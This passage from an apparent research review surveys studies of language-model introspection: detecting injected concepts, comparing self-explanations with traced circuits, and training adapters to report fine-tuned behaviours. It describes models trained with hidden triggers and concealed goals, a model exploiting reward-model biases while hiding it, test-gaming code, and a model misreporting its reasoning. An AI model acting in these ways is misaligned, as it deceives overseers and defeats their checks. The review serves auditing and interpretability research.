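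When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it answered "injection" on 48.5% of the gaslight trials but on just 10.9% of the trials with a real injection. That comparison is a little unfair, because a model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi might reasonably answer that somebody put the thought there. A fairer test also offers "prompt manipulation" as an answer. The table shows the answers of Llama 3.1 70B with one wording of that question.

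| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used the gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama often detected that something had happened but was poor at identifying what. When it reported any interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a gaslight prompt. With another wording, it did no better than chance. The other models that had passed the two-option test also failed this one.

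The result may depend on the layer at which the injection was made. Singh and colleagues used the layer at which each model detected injections best. In the main version of the experiment, this was layer 2 of 80 for Llama 3.1 70B, and a change that early is much like a change to the input. Lindsey's best layer was two-thirds of the way through the model. The three-option test is worth repeating on the Claude models at that depth.

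Singh and colleagues also criticise experiments without injections. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences according to a model's own activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label more. The model did well, but it may not have needed privileged access to its activations, because the sentences described good and bad behaviour and the labels largely followed that difference, which is visible in the text. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input alone, before any layer had processed it, and these classifiers matched or beat the model. When the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

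They found the same problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who asked models to predict how strongly their activations favoured a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier given only the representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. A model may therefore be able to guess a label without detecting its own internal states, even if an experimenter may have to measure those states to compute the label.

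### Detecting an injection after it has stopped

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed the timing of the injection. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about it. The text of that exchange was fixed, so the model could detect the injection only from the keys and values that attention had stored.

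At first, an injection raised the model's probability of answering "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can retrieve earlier internal states and summarised Lindsey's findings. With the document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Decoding the activations at intermediate layers showed a strong "yes" that faded in the last two or three layers. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Injections also barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

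The explanation doesn't help every model. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked Qwen to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Perfect identification would convey log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and Qwen's internal predictions conveyed up to 1.66 bits. The predictions were right almost every time for "programming" and never for "bread". These results seem to contradict the claim that models don't know what has been injected, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering may leave a concept such as "death" more probable, and so more likely to be picked from a list, without the model recognising that anyone injected it. The results therefore show that the content of the injection survives in the stored activations, but not whether the model recognises it as injected.

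A model can also carry information about an internal state without reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour, and they could still decode the state at the point where the answer formed. The model could learn to name the state without error, but without that training it reported pain more often than in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

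### Locating the change

Asking *where* an injection happened avoids the bias towards "yes". Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The models had to give the word's label or answer "none". Guessing among the ten would be right 10% of the time. Average accuracy was 54% for Qwen3 4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B. These scores somewhat overstate the models' general accuracy, because the researchers had kept the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. When nothing was injected, Llama correctly answered "none" only 63% of the time.

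The researchers traced the model's answers to two groups of attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. "Gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position it reports. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one word with router outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position of the second injection. Restoring the gate heads to their normal values suppressed the report, even though the router heads still carried the position.

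In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) obtained a higher score, but their explanation gives the models less credit. Their models read nine numbered sentences, one of which the researchers had altered internally by injecting a vector. OLMo 3 32B, without any post-training, identified that sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. However, the injected vector was four times the length of a typical activation and was added at the first layer. The model scored only 37.7% when the vector was added six layers later.

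The researchers also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model's own answers were still at chance. In a network with random, untrained weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the probe's labels. An untrained network has no self-knowledge, so the architecture alone must carry a trace of the disturbance forward. OLMo later learned to turn an easily readable trace into an answer.

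Whether this counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. Zou and colleagues hold that detecting an internal change can meet Lindsey's criteria, as long as the report doesn't merely put the change into words. Singh and colleagues' stricter standard of second-order computation would require further evidence. More narrowly, some models' reports can, under favourable conditions, depend on activations that no reader of the text could see.

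### What noticing an injection shows about weights

An injected vector is separate from a model's learned goal, since removing it leaves the weights and the goal they encode unchanged. The detection mechanism in Gemma responds to departures from the model's normal processing. A learned goal helps shape that normal processing, so there is no reason to expect the mechanism to detect it as an anomaly.

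Suppose someone injected "the lamp is about to light" into the light-seeking network when nobody had pressed the button. The network might report that something was odd. The button-seeking network can also predict the light and could correctly report the same thing, so the report would not show which of the two goals a network has.

In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told Qwen that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, when they had only injected a vector into its activations. With the explanatory document, Qwen's answers distinguished injected from clean trials with 84% accuracy under this false description and 70% under the true one. So when Qwen detected an injection under the false description, it was confirming a change to its weights that had never happened.

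## Do a model's explanations of its reasoning match the mechanism inside it?

When a model explains how it reached an answer, researchers can sometimes check the explanation by tracing the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a case where the two differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. That is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one.

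### How the model added 36 and 59

The researchers broke the model's activations down into interpretable features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and traced which features influenced others in producing the answer. They found two parallel paths.

One path estimates the sum. Features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so the estimate can be wrong by anything less than 5 and still lead to the right answer.

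| Part of the sum | The model's description | The traced computation |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 |
| First digit | 3 + 5 + the carried 1 = 9 | The whole sum is near 92 |
| Connection between them | The carried 1 | The two results combine at the end |

The model's description is about half right, since both methods start from the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The description is wrong about the first digit, which the model gets from the rough estimate, not by carrying a 1.

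The researchers also found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active outside arithmetic problems. The publication year of a volume of the journal *Polymer* is the volume number plus 1959, and the feature helped the model predict 1995 in a reference to volume 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which shows that the original feature contributes to the calculation.

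The evidence that the model never carries a digit is weaker. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of its findings may be artefacts of the tools. The model could carry in a part of the computation that nobody traced, although the traced paths are enough to produce the answer.

Other models may add differently from Claude. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a generalised helix, a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with a "Clock" algorithm. If so, a model that had read a correct account of how Claude adds could not safely assume that it adds the same way.

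### Why training produces the mismatch

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums in its head without any such guidance. The training loss shows why the two can come apart. For one piece of text that contains the sum and another that contains a person's explanation, the loss is roughly

$$L = -\log P(\text{95} \mid \text{36 + 59 =}) \;-\; \log P(\text{the person's words} \mid \text{How did you add them?})$$

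The first term falls when the model gives 95 a higher probability, whatever method it uses. The second falls when the model predicts what the person wrote, which will often mention carrying. No term compares the explanation with the calculation, so training can reduce both terms to near zero even if the model describes a different method from the one it uses.

The school method also suits someone who writes one digit at a time, starting from the right. The model has to produce 95 in a single forward pass, and two parallel paths probably suit that better.

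People misreport the causes of their behaviour too. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review includes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain themselves by applying shared ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. People who had only read about an experiment tended to name the same causes as those who had taken part.

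Both the shoppers and the model gave an explanation that any well-informed outsider might have given, and neither had to be lying. The comparison holds less well for the quality of the ideas they used, because the shoppers were people drawing on ideas about people, while the model described its own arithmetic using an account of how people add, which is not how it adds.

The evidence also differs between people and models. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that an experimenter cannot set a particular representation inside a person's head and then ask about it. Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the real cause from patterns in people's choices, while researchers with access to a model's activations can change the suspected cause directly.

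### Explanations that depend on what happened inside

Some of a model's statements about its reasoning match the computation. Anthropic asked Claude to write out its steps while solving a problem that needed the square root of 0.64. The steps included the square root of 64, and the researchers found features that represented this intermediate step. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model still worked out that this root was 8.

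The cosine of 23,423 was too hard for the model to compute directly. In one reply, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation. In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave 0.8 as the cosine. Its written steps presented 0.8 as the result of calculating the cosine and left out the division. When the researchers suppressed the features behind that division, the model became less likely to begin its reply with 8. When the user suggested a different answer, the model changed the supposed cosine to match.

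Researchers have also traced the mechanism behind a simpler self-report, "I don't know". By default, Claude declines to answer questions about a person. Features for familiar names suppress this default, so the model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines those about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model said that Batkin played chess. The self-report therefore depends on an internal state, but that state is partly familiarity with the name rather than knowledge of the facts. If the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, that familiarity can suppress the default, and the model then invents an answer.

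### Training a model to describe its own parts

Since ordinary training does not reward agreement between a model's explanations and its mechanism, researchers can add a reward for it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(\mathcal{M}, q) \mid q\big)\big]$$

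Here the target ℳ is the model to be explained, and the explainer ℰ is the model that explains it. For each question q about the target, an interpretability procedure T supplies the correct answer. The loss is low when the explainer gives that answer a high probability. The explainer could be a copy of the target or a different model.

They asked three kinds of question, each with its own check:

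- **What does a feature respond to?** The explainer received the feature's direction as if it were a word in the prompt and had to describe it. If the feature was active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names". Another language model compared each answer with an existing label for the feature.
- **What happens if someone swaps an activation?** The target might be completing "Paris is the capital of" when researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would change to. The researchers then made the swap.
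- **What happens without a hint?** The target saw a multiple-choice question followed by a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The researchers checked by running the target without it.

The table compares a trained copy of the target with an untrained copy and with a different model that had the same training. The first row shows a similarity score out of 100, and the other rows show the percentage of answers that were completely right.

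| Question | Target | Trained copy of the target | Different trained model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a feature | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3 8B) | 40.1 |
| Effect of swapping activations | Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9% |

The copy did better on all three, whether the target was Llama or Qwen. The untrained copies' low scores matter as much. Before training, Qwen predicted that the hint made a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that it did in about half. If the model had information about its use of the hint, it didn't include it in its answers until training rewarded it for doing so.

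But a close relative of the target explained it about as well. Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the same model, scored 77.0 on the features of Llama 3.1 8B, which is not significantly different from the copy's 76.2. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a map from the small model's activations to the large model's. So the advantage seems to come from having similar activations, and a model doesn't have to be explaining itself to benefit. Song, Mahowald and Hu's work on grammar supports this, since similar models predicted each other's preferences best.

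Similarity mattered most when the explainers had to describe whole activations, which mix many features and hadn't appeared in their training. To score each description, the researchers had another model use it to predict where in a text the activation would be strong, then correlated the predictions with the real values. The trained copy of Llama scored 0.50 and the trained Qwen 0.21. Even the untrained Llama scored 0.43, though that was the best of five attempts for each activation. A model that already uses activations in this format has much less to learn than one that must first translate them. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama's feature descriptions had reached 71% of their final score and Qwen's 35%.

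### What those explanations leave out

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly self-explanation, because fine-tuning changes the explainer while the target stays fixed. The trained copy therefore describes the model as it was before fine-tuning. This may be enough for an investigator, who is usually interested in the original model, but nobody has shown that the copy could describe its new weights equally well.

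The explainers also had a lot of help with the first two kinds of question, because researchers picked out an activation or direction and gave it to them as an input. Describing that input is more like translating a foreign word than introspecting. The third kind involves no internal vector, but it asks how the model would behave without the hint, so it resembles Binder and colleagues' self-prediction tasks.

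The answers treated as correct also came from an interpretability procedure, so the explainer can reproduce that procedure's errors. The feature labels were noisy enough that the trained copy's descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better, with a correlation of 0.451 compared with 0.433 for the labels.

None of the three questions requires a complete mechanism, which is the most important gap. In the addition case, a model could succeed at the first by labelling one feature "sums ending in 5" and at the second by predicting how the answer changes when someone swaps an activation. It could do both without being able to explain that one path estimates the sum, another finds its last digit, and the two combine at the end.

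It is also uncertain how much private information a model has to draw on. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's activations do. They trained probes on the activations of three models as each read a question. Overall, a model's own activations had little advantage, mostly because the models tended to get the same questions right. When the researchers considered only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. A probe can read these signals, but the model may be unable to put them into words.

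### Asking about an altered computation

Ferrara tested whether a model can detect that someone has altered its computation, a more basic ability than explaining that computation. In his method, which he calls OWMI, the experimenter changes one internal part of the model while it processes an ordinary benchmark question, for example by zeroing, scaling or replacing an activation. The model must then report whether its computation changed, how confident it is, and where the change occurred.

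Like the injection experiments, OWMI includes sham trials, in which nothing is altered. It also includes two other comparisons. The first uses a random change that damages the output as much as the real one, to test whether the model can distinguish a particular change from general disruption. The second gives an unaltered copy of the model only the visible text and asks it the same questions. To show privileged access, the model's reports should be more accurate than those in both comparisons.

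The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher detection score than a sham trial, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers it reduces to

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(H - F)$$

where H is the share of altered trials on which the model claims a change and F is the share of sham trials on which it does. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does always saying "yes". In one set of trials, Mistral 7B claimed a change 94.9% of the time after an alteration and 89.5% of the time without one. That looks like excellent detection until the false alarms are counted, which bring the score down to about 0.527. Over a much larger set of 3,646 pairs, it fell to 0.501.

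None of the eight open models, which had between 0.5 and 15 billion weights, distinguished real alterations from sham ones. The largest set of trials, 11,216 pairs from two models, gave a score of 0.5007. Ferrara calculates that any real advantage in these trials is probably below 0.0015, which is a stronger result than merely failing to find an effect. Results from the other models' smaller samples varied more, but none of those models clearly beat chance.

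A linear probe on the altered layer's activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes at the deeper layers tested made no errors on 48 held-out examples. A copy of Qwen fine-tuned on 400 random directions also learned to report the change, correctly classifying 100 altered trials with new directions and 100 sham trials. The test used the same kind of alteration at the same layer as the training, so the result shows that a model can learn to report one type of event, but does not show that it can learn to report its computation in general.

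Without the extra training, Qwen answered on every readable trial that nothing had changed, whether or not there had been an alteration. But its average stated confidence in that answer was 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 without one, enough to distinguish the two cases with an AUROC of 0.647. This drop in confidence need not reflect introspection, because a disturbance could make a model less confident about almost anything. The AUROC was also the largest of eight such estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it.

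These results seem to conflict with the injection experiments, in which some models noticed added concepts. Size could explain part of the difference, since Claude, Gemma 3 27B and other successful models were larger than Ferrara's. It can't explain all of it, because Zou and colleagues used models similar in size to Ferrara's, and these could often pick out the word at which a concept had been injected. The type of alteration and the form of the question probably both matter too. Ferrara mostly altered a single layer, and when he asked which layer had changed, the models usually said they couldn't tell.

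The study has some weaknesses. The random change matched the real one's effect properly in only one model, and the observer was always a copy of the same model rather than a stronger one. Some models often failed to give a readable answer, especially after an alteration. Counting those failures as no detection turns the tiny advantage in the largest set into a small disadvantage. These weaknesses don't change the negative result, because the models had already failed the easier comparison with sham trials.

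OWMI provides only indirect evidence about how models explain ordinary reasoning. A model might give a correct stored description of how it adds and still fail to detect damage to the circuit. But the results show that information can pass through a network's later layers without reaching its answer to a direct question. When a model's answer can't draw on the relevant part of a computation, the model can explain that part only from stored knowledge or by inference. The account of carrying the 1 looks like such an explanation.

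### Has anyone tested an account of the circuit behind a goal?

No published study appears to have compared a model's description of the circuit that produces one of its goals with a traced circuit. The experiments on planted tendencies test whether a model can state what it favours. Li and colleagues test descriptions of features and the effects of particular changes, and the addition case concerns a calculation rather than a goal.

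One model almost makes such a test possible. Anthropic studied a version of Claude trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias favoured poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Researchers found features representing the biases that were active in all 100 conversations they tried. Suppressing these features as the model finished a poem cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%, so this behaviour depends heavily on a general tendency to please reward models.

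Another supposed bias favoured chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate", but the features for the biases contributed only weakly. Features for recipes and herbs had stronger paths straight to the word, apparently because training had rewarded chocolate directly. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so both influences mattered.

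A model that knew its mechanism could report that it adds the verse mainly to please a reward model, but suggests chocolate mostly out of a habit specific to recipes. A model that knew only its goal would say it did both to please the reward model, and would be largely wrong about the chocolate. This particular model would be a poor one to ask, because its training also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so a wrong answer could come from concealment as easily as from ignorance.

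## Can a model be trained to report what fine-tuning put in its weights?

Li and colleagues could give their explainer an activation as input, but an ordinary language model can't take weights as input. Researchers who want a model to describe a weight change therefore make the change in the model itself, then train it to describe the effect.

### One adapter for thousands of known changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. A "diff" is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original model's. They make many fine-tuned copies of one model and choose the change in each, so they know the correct description of it. They then train a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own change.

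Let M_i be one of n copies, q_i a question about its change, y_i the correct answer and A the adapter. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log P_{M_i \oplus A}\big(y_{i,t} \mid q_i,\, y_{i,<t}\big)$$

where M_i ⊕ A is the copy with the adapter added, y_{i,t} is token t of the answer and y_{i,<t} stands for the tokens before it. Training changes only the adapter.

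For example, to make a copy whose topic was Harry Potter, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer 270 questions as a Harry Potter fan would, then fine-tuned the copy on the answers. They hid the behaviour by training the copy to bring up its topic only when a message began with a secret code, such as "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three further digits. They also trained it to keep its answers close to the original model's when the code was wrong or missing.

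The researchers then freeze the copy, add the adapter and ask "What topic were you trained on?" without the code. Suppose the correct answer, "Harry Potter", has two tokens, and the copy gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.8, or about 2.53. Training adjusts the adapter to lower this, perhaps to 0.80, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The next copy gets the same question, but its topic might be chess. An adapter that always made "Harry Potter" likely would do badly on that copy, so it can do well across all the copies only by making the answer depend on each copy's weights.

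### Finding hidden topics

Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with new topics. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). For example, the answer "Artistic Expression" scored 4 when the topic was "Art Exhibitions". For comparison, they asked the copies the same question without the adapter. They also asked each copy 20 ordinary questions and had a separate model predict the topic from the replies.

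The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B. The code was the only trigger in the adapter's training data. The other two triggers used a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Plain question | 20 questions | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code at the start | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Zero-width space at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
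| Zero-width space anywhere | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

When the researchers put the correct code in front of the 20 questions, the score rose to 4.73. The adapter therefore did about as well without the code as outside questioning did with it. A GPT-5.1 agent that could question both the original model and the copy, but didn't know the code, did worse than the 20 fixed questions.

The method needs many training copies, but not all 4,660. The score was 2.32 with 36 copies, 4.17 with 291 and 4.73 with 1,165. Each copy of Qwen3 4B cost less than two US cents to train.

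The researchers fine-tuned all these copies with rank-one adapters. When they instead fine-tuned every weight in the test copies, the score stayed at 4.58 for Gemma 3 4B but fell to 2.75 for Qwen3 4B.

Goel and colleagues then tried a task with longer answers. They fine-tuned each copy on 100 invented news stories about the same event and trained a new adapter to report the headline, which no story contained. This news adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3 4B. But each adapter worked only for the question and the kind of change it was trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news copies, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic copies, barely better than plain questioning.

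The method also failed when adapters were trained to report the secret code's three fixed digits instead of the topic. None of the five models tested got any code right in 100 tests. The researchers suspect that this task is harder in principle, because a copy can reveal its topic by producing a little of the hidden behaviour, but to reveal the code it would have to work backwards through the part of the network that recognises it. They compare this to a program that checks a scrambled password, where it is easy to see what the program would print but hard to find the password.

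### A wider range of behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the method work on changes unlike those in its training set. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. One model brings up tidal pools whatever the subject, another always picks the cheapest home, and another adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. Others play down fire risks or answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and some of these categories.

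The correct answers were first-person descriptions, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm". A model might have learned such a sentence from its fine-tuning data, so the researchers removed or rewrote example answers that stated the behaviour. They also included examples in which a false trigger appeared and the model behaved normally.

Adapters trained this way often invent behaviours. To discourage this, the researchers added a stage of direct preference optimisation. They set aside a tenth of the behaviours, had the adapter describe the models that showed them, and used another language model to score each description from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower. They also trained it to prefer the true description over a description of an unrelated behaviour. This stage made correct reports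 more common, both for new behaviours in the familiar categories and for models built in other ways.

Larger models benefited more from the adapter. Without the preference stage, the share of correct reports on new behaviours from the training categories rose from 37.7% for Qwen3 0.6B to 77.3% for Qwen3 14B. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

In a separate experiment with Qwen3 14B, training on more categories also raised the share of correct reports, from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. But on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour, the share reached only 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

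The choice of training examples also affected what the adapters reported. Adding 100 models with harmless roles to the Llama adapter's training set cut its correct reports of certain harmful behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6% on average. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. If so, its reports depend on what was common in its training set as well as on the model it is describing.

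### Sixteen habits and one goal

The test most relevant to goals used a Llama version of the model that exploits reward models. It has 52 habits that serve this one goal, which its makers also trained it to conceal.

Shenoy and colleagues asked the model 100 general questions about its behaviour. Its answers revealed 2 of the 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 had not been trained directly, but the model had picked it up by generalising from the others. This is an impressive result for an adapter whose training examples each described a single behaviour.

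But the model's reports never stated that it was trying to please a reward model. There are at least three possible reasons: the training to conceal the goal may still have worked, the adapter may have had too little training in naming a common cause, or the goal may have been harder to read from the activations than the habits were. The experiment doesn't show which of these applied. Someone relying on the reports would have learned about several odd habits but would have had to guess what connected them.

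### Behaviours that were there already

Everything so far concerns changes made after the original training. A mesa-objective that formed during the original training would be present in both the original model and every fine-tuned copy, so no diff between them would contain it.

Shenoy and colleagues tested a version of this problem with two models from AuditBench. One gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the other wrote code that passed the tests it was given without solving the problem. Neither reported its behaviour when asked directly. Shenoy's team treated each as the original model, fine-tuned copies of it to have other behaviours, and trained an adapter to report only those. With the adapter, the two models reported their older behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers. When the team instead added these older behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22%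 and 26%.

A drop was likely, because every training copy had the old behaviour and no correct answer mentioned it. It is more surprising that the rates stayed above zero, but they are too low to be of much practical use. An adapter added to an unmodified original model often reports behaviours from the training set that the model doesn't have, and someone who didn't already know the truth couldn't tell which tenth of the answers were correct.

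### Side effects that nobody planned

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the trainers weren't thinking about. A company might train a model on ordinary customer-service conversations and find that it refuses fewer dangerous requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report such side effects. They downloaded 213 versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had fine-tuned and published, most of them for unrelated purposes.

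Nobody had written down how these models had changed, so the researchers measured it. They gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and had a language model score how far it complied, from 1 to 5. The change in category c is

$$\Delta e_c = e_c(\text{fine-tuned}) - e_c(\text{original})$$

where e_c is the average score. If the average for cyberattacks rose from 1.2 to 1.9, the change would be 0.7, and the correct report would be that the model had become "substantially riskier" there. Changes smaller than 0.08 counted as "largely unchanged".

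Yoshida and colleagues also redesigned the adapter. In an ordinary introspection adapter, each layer's part works from the layer's input x. Theirs receives what the original weights produce, W₀x, and what fine-tuning adds, Δh, as separate inputs:

$$h_{\text{ordinary}} = W_0x + \Delta h + B A x, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = W_0x + B'\,[A_1 N(W_0x)\,;\, A_2 N(\Delta h)]$$

A and B are trained matrices, N rescales a vector to a standard size, and the semicolon joins two vectors into one. In the new design, the effect of fine-tuning reaches the next layer only after passing through the adapter.

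The hardest test used new fine-tuned models and new categories. The adapter had to report whether each model had become safer, riskier or neither.

| Method | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common training answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
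| New adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The new adapter clearly led on Qwen3, but on Gemma it beat a constant guess by less than one percentage point. These tests were small, since only about a tenth of the 213 models were held out for them. When the models were familiar and only the categories were new, the probe scored higher on average than either adapter. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these classification results don't show a clear practical advantage over a probe.

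A probe can't write a description, though. The researchers also asked for reports of how each model's behaviour had changed, and the new adapter scored higher than the ordinary one for both models in every setting. GPT-5.6 Luna graded these reports against reference reports it had written itself, so the scores may partly reflect similarity to Luna's own way of summarising.

### Reading a change without any clues

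Chen and colleagues train a whole model instead of an adapter. The model, which they call the Reader, starts as a copy of Qwen3 14B. For each training example, they add a frozen weight change to the Reader, ask what the change contains, adjust the Reader's own weights to make the correct description more likely, and then remove the change. The question fits every change equally well, so the Reader can't infer the answer from it. In a quarter of the examples, they add either nothing or random numbers, and the Reader has to answer that it finds nothing to report.

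The changes added facts or behaviours, and training included 8,592 of each. The researchers first checked that the changes had worked. For example, they kept a fact only if the model could answer questions about it after fine-tuning but not before.

The Reader then tried to describe 100 new changes of each type, making 100 attempts at each change. At least one attempt was fully correct for 16% of the behaviours and 2% of the facts. The success rate of a single attempt must be lower, and a user could not tell which of the 100 answers to believe.

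The Reader seldom extracts enough information from the particular weights to state the correct description, but a more sensitive test shows that it extracts some. Chen and colleagues measured the loss on the correct description with the matching weight change added, and then with a change made for a different item of the same type. The loss was 0.1255 per token lower with the matching change, so each token of the correct description was about 13% more probable on average.

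These results look far worse than the scores above 4.5 for hidden topics, but the tasks differ greatly. Goel and colleagues' adapter had to produce a short topic, and a related answer still earned points. The Reader had to choose between facts and behaviours of many kinds and state the right one completely. Shenoy and colleagues' grading was also more lenient, since a report passed if it named the right type of behaviour, even if it got the details wrong.

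### Is this introspection?

Goel and colleagues point out that their method can be described in two ways. Let W be the original weights, Δ the change from fine-tuning and A the adapter. Then

$$(W + \Delta) + A = (W + A) + \Delta$$

The left side is a fine-tuned model with an adapter that helps it describe itself. The right side is an interpreter, W + A, that has been given a change to describe. Both sides are the same network, so no test of its behaviour could show which description is correct. Chen and colleagues' Reader fits the right side more naturally, but differs mainly in how much of the network they train.

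The best reason to call it introspection is that the content of a report seems to come from the fine-tuned model. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-one adapter in a single layer of Qwen3 14B worked 68.9% as well as a full one. Even one fixed vector, the same for every model and every input, more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A fixed vector can't contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so it must be bringing out information already in the fine-tuned model.

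They also looked inside a model that adds safety warnings to every sentence. Even without an adapter, words related to warnings appeared in its middle layers while it answered a question about itself, but these words faded before the last layers. With the adapter, the words lasted long enough to reach the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw the same fading when Qwen detected an injection but did not report it.

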